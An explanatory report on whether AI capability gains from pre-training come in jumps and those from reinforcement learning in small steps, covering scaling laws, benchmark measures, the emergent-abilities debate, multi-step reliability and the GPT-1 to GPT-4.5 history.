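# Pre-training and reinforcement learning: does AI progress come in jumps or in small steps?

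## Two stages of training, and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which produces the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. From 2018 to 2023, models improved mainly because developers ran larger pre-training runs. Since late 2024, a growing part of the improvement has come from RL on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Many observers have concluded from this history that pre-training brings large jumps and RL brings slow, gradual progress. Whether they are right matters to forecasters, because jumps come with less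 warning than small steps.

### Learning from the next token

At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. For example, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 1.39 for 0.25, and 4.61 for 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The pre-training loss is the average penalty on held-out text, which is not used in training, and a lower loss means better predictions.

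Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably and describes pre-training as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In information theory these are equivalent because the higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help.

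Loss describes only the base model. It does not depend on RL, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Comparing models by loss also requires testing them on the same data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one unchanging dataset from its own codebase. Figures from different companies can't be compared directly, because the loss per token depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) raises both problems in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and thinks a measure of pre-training alone leaves out at least half of what matters.

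### One round of reinforcement learning

Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the procedure that most published work on reasoning models uses. Given a mathematics problem with a known answer, for example, the model writes several attempts, which differ because it draws each token at random from its own probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes that attempt more or less likely, and how strongly.

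If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, within limits that keep each update small. Over many thousands of rounds, the model becomes more likely to use methods that lead to right answers. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

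If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. This kind of RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. Wolfe notes that groups with only correct attempts become more common as training proceeds, which wastes part of each batch. Wolfe also notes that one variant of the method discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

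A model gets much more feedback from a given length of text in pre-training than in RL. A passage of 10,000 tokens gives pre-training 10,000 graded penalties, one per token. An RL attempt of the same length may give a single score, and a score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. GRPO applies that score evenly across the attempt, so a mistake in a successful solution gets the same credit as the step that corrected it. The model also has to generate the whole attempt before it can be scored. For these reasons, some argue that RL must be an inefficient way to learn, and several writers have tried to estimate how little information it yields per unit of compute. This argument is incomplete, because next-token loss can weigh a mispredicted comma as heavily as a wrong digit in the final answer, while the RL score depends directly on whether the model solved the problem. The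 smaller amount of information from RL may therefore be more useful.

### Compute and logarithmic axes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A standard approximation for pre-training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Wolfe explains that running the network forward takes about 2N operations per token, and working backward through it to find the adjustments to its parameters takes about twice that. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

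Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer uses about a hundred times as much as it would if it answered directly. When a reasoning model beats its predecessor, part of the gain may therefore come from using more compute on every question.

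These quantities vary so widely that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Pre-training loss L falls with compute C roughly as a power law, L = a × C⁻ᵖ. If the exponent p were 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute would cut a loss of 3.00 to 2.67, and a second would cut it to 2.38. On an ordinary compute axis, the second increase would fill nine tenths of the width, and the curve would seem to drop and then flatten out. When both axes are logarithmic, the same points form a straight line. Wolfe reports that early studies found such lines across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

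Each further stretch of a straight line on these axes takes ten times as much compute as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress. Published RL results often have a similar form. Microsoft AI (2026) built the RL stage of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Wolfe cautions that scaling laws for RL are messier than those for pre-training and differ from study to study in what they measure. Still, both stages need steeply increasing compute for each further gain, so this alone cannot explain why one would move in jumps and the other in small steps.

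RL started with far less compute than pre-training. Wolfe quotes a figure that the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. From that level, a developer could increase RL compute tenfold and raise total training compute by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would bring RL to nearly four times the compute of pre-training.

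### Two measures of capability

Loss does not measure the effects of RL, so comparing the two stages requires measures of what finished models can do. A single benchmark is a poor measure because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so it registers progress only during the short stretch in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but equal differences are meant to represent equal gains. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it does not assume a trend over time. The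 main simplification is that one number stands for all of a model's abilities, so a model that improves only at programming may gain little on the index.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR records how long skilled people take on its tasks, which are mostly in software. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can run unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses. The original paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had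 doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Both measures can make even progress look uneven. On Epoch AI's scale, a rise from 140 to 150 lifts a model's expected score on the benchmark WeirdML from 39% to 59%. The same rise lifts its expected score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of equal difficulty but steeper slope, from 25% to 72%, which would look like a jump to anyone watching only that benchmark. For time horizons, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for the models. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

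METR (2026) put the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction historically, and wider for models near the top of the task suite. The long-run growth rate is more certain. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those times can shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR extended the suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The additions include far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

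### Shape, rate and step

Whether AI progress comes in jumps or small steps is really three questions: how performance changes as compute grows, how fast it improves over calendar time, and how much it improves from one release to the next. People who use the models mostly notice the last of these.

The answers can differ for the same technology. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to some index. If developers multiply their compute by ten every two years, the index rises by 5 points a year. If they start doing so every year, it rises by 10 points a year, though the relation between compute and performance has not changed. Progress can therefore be fast even when a method has poor returns, as long as somebody keeps funding the extra compute. It can also slow when money runs short, even if returns have not fallen. Better algorithms also raise the index at a given level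 of compute.

The size of the step between releases also depends on how often a developer releases models. In the invented series below, capability rises by one point every month. Developer A releases a model every six months and Developer B every two years.

| Month | Capability | A's gain over its last model | B's gain over its last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | first model | first model |
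| 6 | 106 | 6 | no release |
| 12 | 112 | 6 | no release |
| 18 | 118 | 6 | no release |
| 24 | 124 | 6 | 24 |

Customers of B see one enormous improvement, and customers of A see four modest ones, on the same underlying line.

### Measuring a jump

A measure of jumps has to correct for the time between data points. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of abrupt advances in the history of technology, does this by calculating how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the gain since the last data point, then subtracting the time that actually passed. In its example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention brings it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. Developer B's 24-point gain would have taken 24 months on the earlier trend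 and did take 24 months, so the jump is zero. If B's second model had scored 136, the jump would have been 12 months.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons put energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead, measured at the earlier rate of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, put the error rate less than ten years ahead. In computer chess, AI Impacts (2018) counts a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps in language models are better measured in months, because with a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000.

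Whether a result counts as a jump depends on how one draws the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which bends upward faster. A jump also differs from a change of slope, in which the rate of progress rises and stays higher, though the two can happen together. In 1987 a new superconductor put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. When a surprising result appears, nobody can tell whether a faster pace will last, so AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires two discontinuities in a row before recognising a new trend.

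The calculated size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed trend and on measurement error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later. With the seven-month doubling time, that is a jump of roughly six months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, which reduces the jump to about three months. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we hold Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and use the seven-month trend, Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from two months late to almost two years early. A single step between releases is therefore weak evidence of a jump unless it is very large or several measures agree on it.

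This report tests the claim that pre-training advances in jumps while RL advances in small steps. ryan_greenblatt's post offers some evidence for the RL half: RL had grown enormously by August 2025, and progress was somewhat faster than before but without "any very large jumps". But the same passage lists GPT-5 among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and the lack of very large jumps from those runs fits poorly with the pre-training half. If the claim is right, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute should put a model many months ahead of the earlier trend, while the same increase in RL compute should leave it close to that trend. The years in which RL grew most should also show no lasting rise in the rate of progress.

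## GPT-1 to GPT-4: smooth loss curves and sudden abilities

The idea that pre-training brings large jumps comes mainly from four OpenAI models, GPT-1 to GPT-4, announced between June 2018 and March 2023. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pre-training grew by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4. That fits Epoch AI's figure of about 100 times more training compute per generation.

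| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 0.1 billion | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 4 × 10²¹ | about 200× | 8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 80× | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 65× | 34 |

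Only GPT-3's compute can be calculated from published figures, as 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.1 × 10²³. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so that figure is an outside estimate, as is GPT-2's. GPT-1's figure is calculated backwards from Ord's factor of a million.

Training compute rose by a broadly similar multiple from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the second step took roughly twice as long. Compute grew about 30-fold a year during the first step and only about fourfold a year during the second. GPT-4 looked like such a leap partly because almost three years of progress separated it from GPT-3. Users did see an intermediate model, GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT in late 2022.

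### What each model could newly do

GPT-1 needed extra training on labelled examples for every task. With that training, it beat specialised systems on 9 of 12 language benchmarks, according to the Longterm Wiki. OpenAI expected the approach to scale well because pre-training needs no hand-labelled data, and both raw text and compute were becoming more plentiful. GPT-2 could attempt tasks without the extra training, but it usually did them badly. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark.

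GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given 10 to 100 solved cases followed by a new one, it would continue the pattern with no change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions with such examples and 14.6% without them. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 85, up from GPT-2's 55. Readers who tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

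Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with size. Arithmetic was the striking exception, with the 13-billion-parameter version solving fewer than 10% of three-digit additions and the full model solving 80.2%. Memorisation can't explain much of the jump, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 addition problems.

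OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, though OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pre-training data.

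GPT-4's most noticed result was on a simulated bar exam, where it scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates and GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. The score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400, and those 85 marks cover 80 percentile points because most human candidates score between the two totals. The two models scored the same on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate applicants (4 out of 6), and on Advanced Placement English Literature (2 out of 5). People who compared the two models' answers to ordinary user prompts preferred GPT-4's only 70% of the time.

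GPT-4 also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam abilities mainly to pre-training, because the base model did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the finished model.

### The scaling laws

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had worked out how loss depends on scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that three power laws fitted the results:

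- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Each law holds when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. The exponents are the informative part, since the large constants depend on the choice of tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponent for parameters, for example, means that doubling them lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. GPT-3 and its smaller versions then followed the compute law for two more orders of magnitude with little or no deviation.

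The laws also implied that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models of the next two years followed this pattern, growing in size but still training on around 300 billion tokens.

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

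L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The best N and D for a compute budget C are the values that minimise L while 6 × N × D is held equal to C. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents were 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D, and two other methods gave almost exactly 0.50 for both. With exponents of 0.50, ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

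Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training works best when this rate declines to its minimum just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and disputed its confidence intervals.

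To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The gain would appear as a vertical step on a chart of score against compute, but it came from dividing the compute better between model size and training data.

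By 2023 OpenAI could predict a large model's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of much smaller ones. For GPT-4, the curve had the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, and the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's own codebase, the kind of test text it used again for the loss figures it published in 2026. The prediction was accurate, so GPT-4's loss followed the trend of the smaller models and did not jump.

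### How a fifth off the loss can look like a leap

If the compute exponent is 0.05, using 100 times as much compute multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.79, a fall of about 21%. The tenfold increase behind GPT-4.5, which had a muted reception, would cut the loss by 11%, and even the million-fold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-4 would only halve it. The measured fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is in the same range. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5. The logarithms of these perplexities give losses of 3.58 and 3.02, a fall of 16% for about 80 times the compute.

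These numbers understate the change because loss is logarithmic. For example, a fall from 3.00 to 2.38 lowers perplexity from 20 to 11, which is equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens at each position instead of 20. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so a typical passage of 20 tokens becomes about 230,000 times more probable.

Averaging can also hide changes. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 as it learns to add. The average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.00005, which is too little to see on a chart. A model could therefore become competent at arithmetic while its loss curve stayed smooth. One of the main disputes about the GPT series became whether abilities do arrive suddenly or only appear to because of how they are tested.

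### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The paper lists dozens of examples and the scale at which each appeared.

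One example was three-digit addition and subtraction, which GPT-3 models began to manage at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The model trained with that much compute had 13 billion parameters and got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right. Reliable performance came with the full model, which used 13 times the compute, and there was no model between the two. When the ability "emerged" therefore depends on whether that means the first sign of it or reliable performance.

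Forecasters had already been misled by the other example, Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's architecture or training objective was at fault and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, then scored above chance without that change, so larger scale was enough.

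Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might partly explain emergence. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so it can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because emergence also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

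Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring methods explained nearly all of the apparent jumps in ability. Their model assumes that loss per token falls smoothly with model size N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly with size. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, accuracy is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 70% lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising p to 90% lifts it to 59%. Each increase in p reduces the average number of wrong tokens by one, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

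Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sudden jumps came from the scoring method, using models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. Larger test sets also made the curves smoother, even under all-or-nothing scoring, because they revealed low but real success rates in small models that smaller test sets had recorded as zero. The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed cases of sudden abilities. Over 92% of the cases in BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA model, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

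This is strong evidence about arithmetic, and it shows that a jump on an exact-match test is by itself weak evidence of a jump in ability. But Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

The most substantial reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of size. Models with equal loss got equal scores, whatever their size and however much text they had seen. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.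 On the two exam benchmarks, the same flat stretch followed by improvement appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice, a continuous quantity.

The scoring rule therefore cannot be the whole explanation for those exams. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, since scores climbed gradually once they started to rise. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the text and tokens they used, so it can't be used to predict where another developer's model will start to improve. MMLU scores gave no warning of the rise while loss was above the threshold, and they followed an ordinary trend once loss had fallen just below it.

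### What later work has added

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly stopped asking whether emergence is real or an illusion. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some jumps persist when the metric changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. Researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

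Chance in training may partly explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small addition models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The models' results fall into two clusters, good and bad, with few in between, even on a continuous measure. If scale gradually raises the share of runs that end in the good cluster, a chart with one run per size will still show a sudden step. Charts of frontier models usually have only one run per size, because developers can rarely afford to train such a model more than once.

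*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in a single training run, while the loss curve shows no sudden change. This supports the argument that an average such as the loss can hide abrupt learning, although the paper covers changes in small models during training, not differences between smaller and larger models.

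Some theorists think the smooth loss curve may itself consist of jumps. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) mentions a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge, called quanta, some needed far more often than others. The model learns each piece suddenly, but their combined effect follows a power law. The same paper derives the power law instead from two statistical properties of language, so a smooth loss curve does not prove that quanta exist.

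Some abilities may also share a cause. Brown and colleagues noticed that larger models gain more from examples in the prompt, and that GPT-3 could rarely unscramble words without them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that many emergent abilities are this one skill of learning from the prompt, applied to different tests. If so, dozens of apparent jumps at similar scales are much weaker evidence than dozens of independent jumps would be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, prompt and test subset change, and if researchers can identify a mechanism.

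### Long chains of steps

The arithmetic behind exact-match scoring also applies to tasks with many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. Then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s: H = ln(s) / ln(p).

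| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing a 500-step task from almost zero to 61%, though on a benchmark of single steps progress would seem to have stalled. METR's time horizons have doubled about every seven months, which under these assumptions requires only that the error rate halve in each period, for example from 4% to 2% to 1%. Each halving adds fewer points to a single-step score than the one before, so task length can grow exponentially at a steady rate while the benchmark seems to flatten out.

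This alone does not turn a 21% fall in loss into a leap. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a 21% fall in the error rate increases the length by only about 26%, and a tenfold increase needs a tenfold fall in errors. Errors may well fall faster than the average loss, because part of the loss is uncertainty that no model can remove, such as which of several good words a writer will pick. If 2.0 of a loss of 2.5 is of this kind, cutting the total by 10% to 2.25 halves the part that the model can still improve. But the scaling laws describe average predictions and don't describe how quickly mistakes on real tasks disappear.

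Sinha and colleagues tested whether models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task only requires doing the same step accurately many times, without planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models in two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

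With a constant reliability of 99%, it would have reached 69. It fell short because its accuracy per step declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their size did not prevent the decline when the history contained mistakes. Real chains can therefore be shorter than the formula predicts.

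Reasoning models did not have this problem. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four additions. R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. The jump from V3 to R1 is as abrupt as any in the GPT series, and it did not require a larger pre-training run, though some of R1's advantage comes from extra inference compute.

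The test is artificial, and success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. It also gives no credit for catching and fixing mistakes, which a good agent can often do. Correction would make real chains longer than the formula predicts, while the influence of past errors makes them shorter. The table above therefore shows how lengths can grow, but it is not a forecast for any particular model.

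### When a threshold matters in practice

A jump caused by a pass/fail threshold still matters when the threshold is part of the task itself. A program either runs or crashes, and one false step makes a proof invalid. But a translation with one wrong word in fifty is still useful, so counting only perfect translations as correct would misrepresent how much a model had improved.

The time spent checking and correcting a model's work can also create a threshold. Suppose a 50-step task takes a person an hour, checking a model's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes the task whenever the attempt is wrong. At 97% reliability per step, the model succeeds 22% of the time and the average job takes 67 minutes, which is longer than doing it without the model. At 99%, it succeeds 61% of the time and the average job takes 44 minutes. An employer might adopt the second model and ignore the first,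 though their reliability per step differs by only two percentage points. Similarly, a model that gets most steps of a dangerous task right may be harmless until it improves slightly.

Forecasters can get some warning of a sudden ability by tracking an underlying quantity that changes smoothly. They need large tests, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. They also have to choose the right quantity in advance. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval by extrapolating the average logarithm of the success rate from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and the predictions were good for most groups of problems. The method works only on problems that even the small models solve occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, where a new ability would be most likely to appear. The GPT-4 report acknowledges that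 "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

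## GPT-4.5: ten times the pre-training and a muted reception

On 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model it had trained. The company scaled up pre-training, then fine-tuned the model with much the same methods it had used for GPT-4o, its cheaper May 2024 successor to GPT-4. It did not train GPT-4.5 to write out a chain of thought. Most of the gain therefore came from the base model, so GPT-4.5 is a good test of whether a bigger pre-training run brings a jump.

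### How large the run was

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Most observers take this to mean about ten times GPT-4's compute, although a more efficient model would need less compute for the same result. The name fits this reading, because each whole-number generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, and half of that step on a logarithmic scale is a factor of ten.

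Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5, probably between May and September 2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the run achieved 40% of that, it used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. That is 6 to 27 times the compute of GPT-4, which is consistent with a tenfold increase.

Epoch AI's list of the largest models has a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI inferred it from how much compute a model with GPT-4.5's benchmark scores would normally need. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would also mistake a huge run with disappointing scores for a small run, so it can't show whether the extra compute improved the model as much as expected.

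### Price, scores and reception

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, according to Data Phoenix, so the new model was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). They include results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier.

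| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
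| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test listed, and its mathematics score was almost four times as high, without any training in long reasoning. Its clearest lead over o3-mini was in factual knowledge, which a model picks up mainly in pre-training. But o3-mini scored much higher in mathematics and bug fixing, the areas that attracted most attention at the time. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of GPT-4.5 at around 30 minutes, between those of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers over those of GPT-4o 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question.

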